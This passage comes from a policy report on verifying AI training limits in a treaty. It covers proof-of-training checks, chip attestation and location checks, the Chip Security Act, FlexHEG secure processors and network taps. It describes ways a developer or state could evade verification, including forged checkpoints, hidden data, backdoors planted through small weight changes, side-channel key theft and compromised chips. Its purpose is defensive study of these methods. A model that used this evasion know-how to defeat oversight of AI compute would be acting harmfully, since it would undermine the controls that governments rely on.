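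*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes two ways to make forgery harder. The first is to fix the random choices in a training run. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a number of its own choosing, and uses the result to generate both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes even one bit of the dataset, the same procedure gives a completely different order, which will not match the checkpoints. The developer therefore can't pick convenient starting weights or tailor the data to reach a chosen result.

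The second is a test of memorization. A model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the transcript lists certain web pages in the seventh segment, the model's predictions of those pages should improve abruptly at the seventh checkpoint. A verifier can measure this by running the model on a sample of the pages, without repeating any training.

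Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to a billion parameters. They then simulated several kinds of cheating:

- When they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data.
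- When they made up checkpoints by blending two real ones, the memory test exposed them using only 1% of the data.
- When they left out some of the declared data, the memory test picked up omissions as small as 5% of a segment.
- When they added undeclared data to one segment, the memory test saw nothing, since the verifier cannot test for text it does not know about. However, the weights changed suspiciously much in that segment, and re-running it confirmed the cheating. This worked with 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% more of a different kind (computer code).

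When they use 1% of the data, the new tests take 1.3% as much compute as the training run, not counting any segments the verifier re-runs. For a run on 32,000 chips, this is equivalent to using about 420 chips for the length of the run. A trusted cluster of that size would be expensive but not unreasonable.

The results are encouraging, but the field is at an early stage. At six operations per parameter per token, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 15 million times less than a run of 10^26. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, which is a good sign, but weaker near the end of training. Choi and colleagues had no proof that their tests would stop a new kind of attack, and they listed several that might get through. For instance, a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments. If it tampered with one of 18 segments and the verifier re-ran two at random,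 the chance of re-running the altered segment would be 11%. The tests also miss very small changes to the weights, which can be enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

The verifier must also examine the training code. Baker and colleagues describe a prover that submits "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Every segment would then match when re-run, even though the model never learned anything from the declared data.

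Reinforcement learning is now a bigger gap than any of these. The scheme requires the developer to hash the dataset before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own data during training. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply in this case. In 2023 this excluded a fairly small part of most training runs, but a verifier today could not treat it as a minor exception.

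### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have made particular checks faster or more private, but even combined they do not yet provide a working version of Shavit's scheme. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to catch the backdoors that Choi's tests miss. Its auditor checks each training step as soon as it finishes, by repeating the update for only the last layers of the model. On models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, this detected steps in which as little as 10% of the data carried hidden triggers. Each check took a third as long as the training step, so checking every step of our 32,000-chip run would occupy more than 10,000 chips. The auditor also needs access to the weights and data throughout training. This could suit a company worried about a rogue employee, but a rival government would never get such access.

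Other researchers have gone back to zero-knowledge proofs, which would remove the need for a trusted cluster. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning, but proving a full training run remains far too slow.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) avoids the problem by proving the finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves what the model scores on it without revealing the weights. Proofs for the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The auditor can check each proof in under half a second. One of the scores the method can prove gives the model's perplexity, so it might eventually supply the trustworthy measurement that OpenAI's pacing proposal needs. But the method cannot show how much computation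 or what data went into the model, and a developer could commit to a weak model while keeping a stronger one secret.

### Who signs the firmware

None of this newer work settles whose firmware the two governments would trust. If an American company writes it, a Chinese verifier inspecting American data centres has to believe that the company did not give the US government a way to turn off the logging. Shavit raises the possibility of such collusion between chipmaker and prover. Chinese data centre operators using the same chips would worry instead about theft, because firmware that can read a chip's memory and copy the weights could also be used to steal them.

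Shavit recommends that chipmakers use open designs for the security components, such as Google's OpenTitan, so that anyone can look for backdoors. This would help a government check the design, but it would still need to know that the chip in the rack matches it. Shavit leaves tampering during manufacture and delivery outside the scope of the scheme, but two rival states that depend on the same few factories would find it hard to exclude.

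### What a genuine transcript leaves out

Inspectors can learn little about what a model is for, even from a transcript that passes every test. Shavit notes that training a model for a good purpose takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. Often the data are similar too. For example, a model that finds security flaws so that software companies can fix them is trained on much the same data as one that exploits them. A rule that inspectors can check therefore has to refer to something measurable, such as the amount of computation or a test score, rather than the developer's intentions.

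A transcript also does not show where the data came from. If a developer gets around a cap by training a small declared model on the outputs of a large secret one, the small model's transcript will be accurate and pass every test. Inspectors would have to find one of the chips that trained the large model to discover it.

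## Chips that report their own state and location

Shavit's monitoring runs in the firmware, so a verifier needs to confirm that thousands of chips in a rival's data centre are running the approved version. Recent AI chips can already produce signed evidence of this, a feature chipmakers added for commercial customers. US lawmakers now also want chips to report their location, to catch smugglers. China suspects that such features could be used to spy on its data centres or switch them off.

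### How attestation works

An *attestation* is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. It uses a pair of matching numbers called keys. The chip signs data with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. There are four steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a private key in the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which it signs with a key of its own, the *root key*.
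2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the firmware it is loading. Engineers call this hash a *measurement*.
3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the measurement and the number together, so its owner cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The verifier uses the root key to check the certificate and the certificate to check the signature. It then compares the measurement with the hashes of approved firmware.

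Nvidia offers this as part of Fleet Intelligence, its free software for monitoring large numbers of chips. A program on each server collects the signed measurements and sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware. The customer sees a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, but only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software can monitor the older H100 but not attest it.

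Attestation is often used with a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area like the secure enclaves that Reuel and colleagues would use to certify a tested model. In an AI server, this area can include both the main processor, which runs the developer's program, and the AI chip, which does most of the arithmetic. The main processor can then produce its own attestation, with a hash of the software that started inside the area.

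Cloud customers use these features to protect themselves from whoever owns the machines. A bank, for example, can check that a server is in the right state before sending it any data. Under a treaty, however, the owner of the machines is the party most likely to cheat, and may also have written the software.

On current AI chips, a valid report proves that the chip is genuine and had approved firmware and settings at the time of the check. It does not show what the chip computed, because training and inference use the same firmware. A report from the main processor helps a little because it can identify the training program, but the program reads its data and settings after it starts, and the same program could train a harmless model or a prohibited one. To show which it trained, the developer would have to include hashes of the data and weights in the reports, and the verifier would again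 have to check a transcript.

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated the protected areas of commercial processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, not prevent it. This standard is more realistic, but someone has to examine the chip for signs of tampering. Remote reports could therefore reduce the number of inspections but not replace them.

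### From one chip to a cluster

If a verifier receives a valid report every day from each of the 32,000 chips in the earlier example, it knows that 32,000 genuine chips had approved firmware. The measurements in those reports would be the same whether the chips spent the 90 days on a single run of 10^26 FLOP or on 32 separate runs of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, each well below even the EU's threshold.

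Ansari notes that the H100 already counts its operations and the data it exchanges with other chips. If the chips signed these readings, the verifier could add up the computation, but could not tell one run of 10^26 FLOP from 32 smaller runs with the same total. The counters are also easy to reach through the firmware, because engineers designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest of three designs for on-chip metering, at least against an owner who wants to cheat.

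The two cases differ in which chips exchange data. In a large run, thousands of chips constantly combine their results, while chips working on separate runs don't need to. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, which could let a verifier confirm which ones worked together. A rule could then limit the size of a connected group. They treat this as a separate mechanism with its own unsolved problems, since a report from a single chip doesn't show which others it worked with.

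A perfect map of the connections between chips would not show that a training run had moved from one group of chips to another. A developer could train a model on one group for a month, save the weights, and continue on a second group that never exchanges data with the first. To recognise this as one run, the verifier would need hashes of the weights entering and leaving each group.

A chip that sends no reports may be broken, switched off, or running something its owner wants to hide. The verifier therefore needs an agreed rule for what happens when a chip fails to report, as well as the registry of chips that Shavit's scheme requires.

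### Who holds the root key

Nvidia controls its attestation system by signing the certificates, deciding which firmware counts as approved, and running the service that returns the result. A foreign verifier that had the certificates and the reference values could do without that service by comparing a chip's report with those values on its own computers.

The other two are harder to take away from the manufacturer. Whoever holds the root key can issue a certificate for a chip that does not exist, and a verifier receiving reports over a network could not tell that it was fake. Whoever approves the firmware can approve a version with a hidden function, and the measurement will still match because it shows only that the chip loaded the approved version.

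Attestation therefore doesn't remove the risk of collusion that Shavit raised. A Chinese verifier would have to trust Nvidia's certificates as well as its firmware, and an American verifier would have the same problem with Chinese-made chips in a Chinese data centre.

Inspectors from both governments could record each chip's public key as it left the production line, so that the manufacturer could not later add chips that don't exist. The governments would still have to examine the firmware's code and confirm that the approved version was built from it. This is one reason some researchers want to add a purpose-built secure processor to AI chips, while others would monitor the data centre's network cables instead of trusting the chips at all.

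### What a fast reply proves

A chip that can prove its identity can also help to prove roughly where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method, which uses trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends a signal to the chip, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures how long this took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

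**greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 2,000 km in 10 milliseconds. A chip that replies over fibre within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,000 km away. (Radio signals through air travel about half as fast again, so a verifier that cannot rule out a radio link has to allow 1,500 km.)

If an owner declares that a chip is in Malaysia, a landmark server in Singapore can test the claim by timing the chip's reply. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km from Singapore, which rules out Hong Kong and all of mainland China.

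A slow reply proves much less, because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, might take 30 milliseconds to reply on a poor connection, and the verifier could not then rule out that the chip was in China. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. An owner can delay replies to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

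This is why the think tank IAPS considers the method hard to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes it as much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls. It works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a server there would need to receive a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to show that a chip had not crossed. The method also depends on the private key staying inside the chip. If someone copied the key, another machine could reply in the chip's place.

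Verifying a treaty would require more precise locations than enforcing export controls does. Export officials want to know whether a chip is in China at all, but most of the proposed agreements would let China keep chips on its own territory. The verifier would want to know whether a chip was in a declared data centre or a secret one in the next province, and locating it to within 1,000 km isn't precise enough to tell. A server inside the declared building could locate the chip much more precisely, but an uncertainty of one millisecond in the signing time would still leave a margin of 100 km. Signal delay would be more useful for detecting chips that a party had moved to a country outside the agreement.

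Location verification also cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be providing cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time is infeasible at scale. That objection applies less to periodic checks, which do not follow a chip continuously.

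### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to put location checks into law is the US Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. It is meant to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which would be enough for about 14 clusters of 32,000 chips. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody can count undetected smuggling.

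A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). It was still not law in early December. Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. The defence bill still needed a vote, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

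The Act may require less than is commonly assumed. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website would have accepted regular on-site audits, or a US company's certification that all its chips were accounted for, instead of timing signals. An August amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". According to Eastland, the version bound for the defence bill would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The department's rules would therefore determine how much of the location evidence must come from the chips themselves.

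Methods for checking a chip's location differ greatly in quality. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who assessed five kinds of location check with two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Only physical inspections and signal timing met their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inventory tools and video inspections were among those that fell short on security. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. They still considered signal timing seriously limited, and would reserve inspections for following up suspicious results.

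These findings apply to export enforcement, where a check is useful if it produces leads and makes smuggling more expensive. An export regulator that finds half the missing chips has done quite well, but for a treaty verifier, the remaining half may be enough for a prohibited training run.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

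### Nvidia's software

Nvidia's own actions are better evidence that some form of tracking is possible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced the monitoring service that became Fleet Intelligence. The software was optional, customers would install it themselves, and it could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. It became generally available in May 2026. On 30 November, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia said it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia describes it as a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of customers' products, and that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites.

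Nvidia says the software monitors more than 100,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the software covers about half a percent of them. Smugglers are also unlikely to install it on a stolen chip, although the chip's absence from a customer's inventory could alert Nvidia.

It is unclear how well the location check works. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes a simple version of signal timing that relies on security features already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's technical description from May explains the integrity check in some detail but not how the software would determine location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds without giving a timetable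 or the exact method that audits would use. The number of chips covered therefore measures how widely customers have installed the software, but not whether it would catch a determined smuggler.

### China's objection

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

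Nvidia denied the allegations. It said in its December 2025 announcement that its chips "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". This is compatible with what Foster says he heard, if "hardware tracking" means a component built to track the chip. The hardware provides an identity and a signature, which separate software can use to estimate the chip's location. But this distinction may not reassure a Chinese buyer who worries about being tracked.

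American supporters of the Act can reasonably argue that the check is narrow. It does not need to reveal what a chip is computing. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says that companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the Act would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Supporters can also argue that an honest buyer loses little by confirming that its chips are where it said they would be.

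China's best argument is that even if today's chips contain no kill switch, a future law could require one, and the manufacturer would have to comply. Infobae also reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to verify its licence before it could go online. O'Gara and colleagues discuss location checks alongside ways of locking chips in prohibited places, and mention deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls.

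Some Americans share a milder form of this concern. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in US technology. If the controls weakened that trust, foreign buyers would have another reason to switch to chips whose root keys the US has no influence over.

### What both governments could accept

Public evidence does not support the claim that Nvidia's chips have a backdoor, but China's distrust of American control over them is still reasonable. Even a true denial from the manufacturer would not be enough for a treaty. The chips' owner would need to be able to check that the reporting function could do nothing else.

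One way to allow this would be to separate reporting from control. The two governments could agree on a short, fixed format for the reports and let the owner read each one before it left the building. They could also require both governments to approve any change to the reporting firmware, and ban functions that let an outsider disable a chip. Fleet Intelligence has some of these features, since its data collection program is open source and can only read from the chips. But publishing that program does not show what the firmware underneath it does, and Nvidia can still change the firmware without China's approval.

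A ban on remote shutdown would also have drawbacks. Some American officials want a way to disable smuggled chips, and some proposals for AI treaties rely on hardware that stops a prohibited run automatically. A mechanism that only reports would leave the response to a violation entirely to governments.

If the Act passes, engineers will learn how location checks perform on large numbers of chips, which would help in designing a treaty. Its passage may also make the checks less acceptable to China, because their first large-scale use would be to enforce American export controls against it. Under a treaty, American data centres would have to send China the same kind of reports about their own chips, but the Act covers only chips sent abroad.

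## Adding a purpose-built secure processor to AI chips

Attestation on current AI chips shows which firmware a chip loaded but not what it computed, and the manufacturer controls the whole system. A second, simpler processor could address both problems if it could read everything going in and out of the AI chip and any government could inspect its design. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed such a device, called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG. It is flexible because its rules are software, so governments could change them after the chips were in use. One of the colleagues, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had the original idea, and the agency commissioned three further reports in 2025.

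### Inside the enclosure

The AI chip, its memory and the secure processor sit together in a sealed enclosure. Data and instructions for the chip pass through an *interlock*, a gate where the secure processor can read, encrypt or block them. The device can verify the chip's work by signing statements about it, which the owner may pass on to others, and can enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) treats enforcement as optional.

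The enclosure has to be much stronger for enforcement than for verification. For verification, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider it enough that inspectors can tell when someone has opened many of the enclosures. The risk of detection deters a state that wants to appear compliant, but a state that has decided to leave the treaty may not mind being seen breaking them open. To hold that state to a promise about future training, the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can remove the secure processor.

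One design runs a fine wire mesh through the walls of the enclosure and constantly measures the mesh's electrical resistance. Drilling through a wall changes the resistance, which triggers the device to erase its secret keys. The device can also blow microscopic fuses throughout the AI chip, which ruins the chip permanently. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

### Following a FLOP cap through the device

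Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^26 FLOP, and a developer trains a model on the 32,000 chips of the earlier example. Petrie and colleagues propose that the secure processors attach a signed *receipt* to each intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. In outline, this would work as follows:

1. The secure processors write random starting weights into the chips' memory, with a receipt for zero operations. If the developer supplied the weights, it could start from a model it had already trained.
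2. Each chip works on its share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. Its secure processor counts the operations and signs a receipt for the result.
3. The chip sends the result and receipt to other chips over an encrypted link, and the secure processors there check the signature.
4. The chips combine their results into new weights, and the secure processors add the operations from this step to the total for the old weights. The cluster performs 1.28 × 10^19 operations per second at 40% utilisation, so a ten-second step adds 1.28 × 10^20.
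5. After about 780,000 steps, or 90 days, another step would take the total over the cap. The secure processors block it.
6. The developer receives a signed statement that the model with a particular hash took no more than 10^26 FLOP. It does not have to reveal the exact total, the data or the code.

The addition in step 4 is difficult because the secure processor must recognise the history that chips share and count it only once. Halfway through the run, for example, every chip starts from the same weights, which already have a total of 5 × 10^25. If the processor combined results from two chips by adding their full histories, it would get 10^26 and stop the run at the halfway point. Petrie and colleagues list this problem among their open questions.

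The count also depends on how far the parties trust the AI chip, whose internal design is a trade secret. If they trust only the secure processor's clock, the processor could assume that the chip always runs at peak speed. This would never undercount as long as the stated peak is correct, but it would record a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation as 2.5 × 10^26. The secure processor could count more precisely by repeating random samples of the chip's work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that double-checking one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take a secure processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

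Receipts can miss computation that reaches the model indirectly. For example, training text written by a larger, secret model would arrive as an ordinary file, with no receipt for the computation that produced it. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring developers to keep verifiable records of their training data so that someone can check for such text.

A developer could also train several networks separately, each below the cap, and send each question to whichever network handles it best. This would not work with most current *mixture-of-experts* models, because their experts are parts of one network and exchange data constantly during training, so their receipts would be combined. Petrie and colleagues call this a weakness with mixture-of-experts systems, which is too broad. A regulator could look for many similar runs taking place at once, but would then need reports from developers as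 well as receipts.

The secure processors could enforce an evaluation in much the same way. When a model reached a set FLOP total, they would block further training until it took an automated test and scored below the danger level. This would prove that the developer ran the test on the right model at the right time, but not that the test was a good one.

### Who can change the rules

The secure processor accepts new firmware only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it (a *k-of-n* rule). For example, if five states hold keys and four must sign, no state can change the firmware alone, and any two can block a change. The firmware's source code would be public, so chip owners could check what they were installing.

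An owner who disliked a new rule could choose not to install it. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that each chip stop working unless it receives a new licence, perhaps every three months, that specifies the oldest firmware the chip can run. The licence is a small signed file, so someone can carry it into a data centre that has no internet connection. The secure processor also needs a clock that runs while the chip is off, because if it counted only hours of use, an owner could save up permitted time by leaving chips idle.

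Choosing how many signatures to require is difficult. The United States and China would each probably insist on a veto, which requiring four of five signatures would not give them. But if licences also need both countries' signatures, either government could stop every chip in the system within three months by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne allow different kinds of update to need different approvals, which suggests a partial solution. A new rule could require every state's signature, while renewing a licence under existing rules could require only one or two.

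As another safeguard, the 2024 proposal includes a basic version of the firmware that owners can always go back to. This version would limit only the size of clusters. It would stop the signatories from gradually adding intrusive rules and keep chips running if the states fell out. However, a company in the middle of a 32,000-chip run would still have to break up its cluster. A version that nobody can withdraw is also risky, because if someone found a security flaw in it, owners could still go back to it.

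The signatories could use an update to change the list of signatories. Under a four-of-five rule, four states could remove the fifth unless the original firmware prevented it.

### Limiting the links between chips

Chips training a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, so a limit on cluster size can restrict communication between chips instead of counting operations. Chips in a permitted group can communicate at full speed, and all other communication is slow.

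O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a *fixed set*, chips belong to a group set in advance and can never have fast links to chips outside it. With an *adjustable cap*, each chip checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect and accepts connections up to a limit that a regulator can raise or lower. In both versions, encryption could enforce the restriction, because a chip without the right key cannot use the data it receives.

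If the limit were 1,000 chips, a group working at the speed of the earlier example would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. To finish in 90 days, a developer would have to combine 32 groups. Each group could train its own copy of the model on different data, but the groups would have to keep merging their changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 2 terabytes. If each group could send only 10 megabytes per second outside the group, a single exchange would take more than two days, whereas chips in conventional training exchange changes after every step.

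This protection depends on how people train models. If a developer learned to compress the changes a hundredfold, an exchange would take 33 minutes, and the developer could also find ways to exchange them less often. O'Gara and colleagues warn that progress in decentralised training, which spreads a run over distant clusters, could defeat the limits. A regulator would have to keep lowering the permitted speed, which would burden everyone else more.

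They also point out that a cheater may need to tamper with only a few chips. One compromised chip in each group could pass along the combined changes from the rest to other groups. Only 32 chips out of 32,000 would be compromised, and inspectors choosing chips at random would have to examine more than 2,000 to have a 90% chance of finding one of them. Limits on links are therefore much more vulnerable to tampering than a scheme that forces a cheater to alter every chip used for cheating.

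The restrictions would burden some honest users more than others. The bandwidth limit would barely affect a chatbot service. At 50 tokens per second, a user receives roughly 200 bytes of text per second, so 10 megabytes per second would be enough for about 50,000 users. Scientists running a simulation on thousands of chips would need special permission. A cloud company could no longer freely regroup its chips to suit each customer, and if each set of chips were fixed, it might struggle even to replace broken ones. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an unsolved problem.

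Moving files would also be slow, since loading a 2-terabyte model at 10 megabytes per second takes more than two days. Petrie and colleagues would reduce this delay by applying the limit to the average rate over several days, so users could load a model quickly and then send little data until the work was done. They would also exempt backups that only the same group of chips can decrypt.

### Keeping the owner out

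O'Gara and colleagues wrote up an August 2024 workshop of researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. Petrie was a co-author, so the report is not an independent review of FlexHEG. They found that much of the research on protecting chips from tampering concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so an enclosure that keeps out drills and probes must also let heat out.

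The closest existing products are sealed processors that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken these, although researchers did break an older IBM model. It is unknown whether they would withstand an attack by a state. The tools for attacking chips are getting cheaper, including electron microscopes that can image a chip's circuits and ion beams that can alter them.

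An attacker may be able to work out a secret key without opening the enclosure by studying *side channels*, which are unintended sources of information such as changes in a chip's power use, electromagnetic field or sound. An owner who obtained the signing key this way could forge receipts for any computation, and the enclosure would show no damage. O'Gara and colleagues call for more research on shielding chips against such attacks, and for mathematical proofs that the most critical parts of the design work as intended.

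Tamper sensors can also go off by mistake, which matters much more in a large cluster. If each enclosure had one false alarm per century on average, a cluster of 32,000 would have 320 a year, or almost one a day. If every alarm destroyed a chip, the owner would lose 1% of its chips each year. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce the losses but make it easier to tamper with a chip undetected.

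The manufacturer of the secure processor could also have hidden something in it. One proposal is to put three processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and have them vote, so that a single compromised processor could not approve a false statement. This is a good solution when an American verifier has to rely on Chinese hardware, or the reverse, but the two governments would have to agree on who makes the third processor.

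### Surveillance and shutdown

A processor that can read everything an AI chip does, and stop it, would be well suited to spying and coercion. Americans objected to a similar device in the 1990s, when the National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have given US agencies a way to listen to encrypted phone calls. O'Gara and colleagues write that privacy concerns and technical flaws kept it from wide use.

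The designers have a fairly good answer to concerns about spying. The device would be in data centres, not in phones or laptops. It would send nothing out without the owner's knowledge and could work with no outside connection. Its design would be open to inspection, and governments could take apart random samples to test them. A Chinese company would therefore have much more reason to trust the device than to trust Nvidia's firmware.

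Petrie and colleagues have a weaker reply to the concern about shutdown. They keep the self-destruct circuit separate from the secure processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But if the chips need regular licences, the signatories can still stop them by not renewing those licences. A verification-only device avoids this problem, and the 2025 overview argues that it would give states no coercive power they did not already have. However, it could only help to reveal a violation, not stop one.

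Petrie and colleagues also argue that governments could already force cloud companies to monitor and restrict their customers. That is true, but they accept that the device could make surveillance and control more efficient. Requiring several states to sign each rule protects those states from one another. It gives much less protection to a country without a key, or to citizens whose governments all want the same restriction. Petrie and colleagues suggest legal and perhaps constitutional limits on what the rules may cover, but these would help only where courts can enforce them.

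Even enforcement would not permanently bind the most powerful states, because a state that can make its own AI chips could leave the agreement by producing new ones without the device. This would take time, and other governments might notice.

### Cost, time and what exists

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers might tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% if leaders strongly supported the scheme. These figures are targets for designers, not estimates of what a finished device would cost. The device would also need to encrypt traffic between chips, which Petrie and colleagues calculated would use about 3% of an H100's computing power without dedicated circuits. The H100 already has such circuits for some of its connections, and commercial demand for security may lead chipmakers to add more.

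Time is a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build the device into all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between about September 2030 and late 2034, well after the same report's 2027 target for large-scale deployment. Even then, a government willing to wait could use the older chips for a secret run, although they would be uncompetitive for a company racing to build the best model.

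The prototypes the designers describe are much simpler than the full proposal. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build demonstration devices from standard parts for less than $5,000 each, most of it for the AI processor. They did not expect the devices to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025 a prototype could measure power use in detail, which can help identify the kind of work a chip is doing. This is still far from an interlock that can read and block the chip's data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still called FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". In April 2026 *The Open-Weight Paradox* treated FlexHEG as a proposal and said that full governance functions built into chips were not yet available for most hardware.

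Several of the parts already exist. Nvidia's chips contain small general-purpose processors that new firmware might adapt to the task, and Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Petrie and Aarne are most hopeful about the network card, which connects AI chips to the rest of a cluster. Data centre owners can buy this card from a different manufacturer, and replacing it could be much quicker than redesigning the AI chip, though a determined owner might also find the card easier to bypass.

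## Monitoring existing data centres through their network cables

A government that wants to verify a training limit soon could attach *network taps* to the cables of existing data centres, since it cannot wait for chips with secure processors to replace the ones in use. A tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, and stock exchanges already use taps to record trading. Taps need no change to the AI chips, and neither side has to trust those chips.

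A tap at the edge of a data centre cannot reveal what happens inside, but most results are useless until they leave the building. The verifier therefore aims to account for everything that leaves. If it can confirm that every outgoing answer is the one a declared model really gives to the question that came in, a prover that secretly trains a model there cannot take the model out or sell its answers.

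### Recording the traffic and checking it

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* builds on a 2025 scheme by Harack and colleagues at Oxford. In that scheme, narrow-purpose verification hardware commits to the traffic crossing a "digital perimeter" around a cluster, and a data centre that both sides have verified examines the records later. This division is sensible because the recording devices have to be on every cable but do one simple job, while the complicated checks can happen in a few places.

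But the shared data centre, like Shavit's trusted cluster, needs processors that both governments trust. Another Oxford group, Ilhan and colleagues, surveyed ways to check how a chip was designed and made. According to *Fingerprinting*, they concluded in 2026 that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. A factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits, and no software update can repair the damage.

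*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) avoids this problem by having each side bring its own computers and compare results. Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which copies the light from one cable into two. Cankaya wants a system that engineers could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya published the design as a working draft to invite corrections.

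### Following one request

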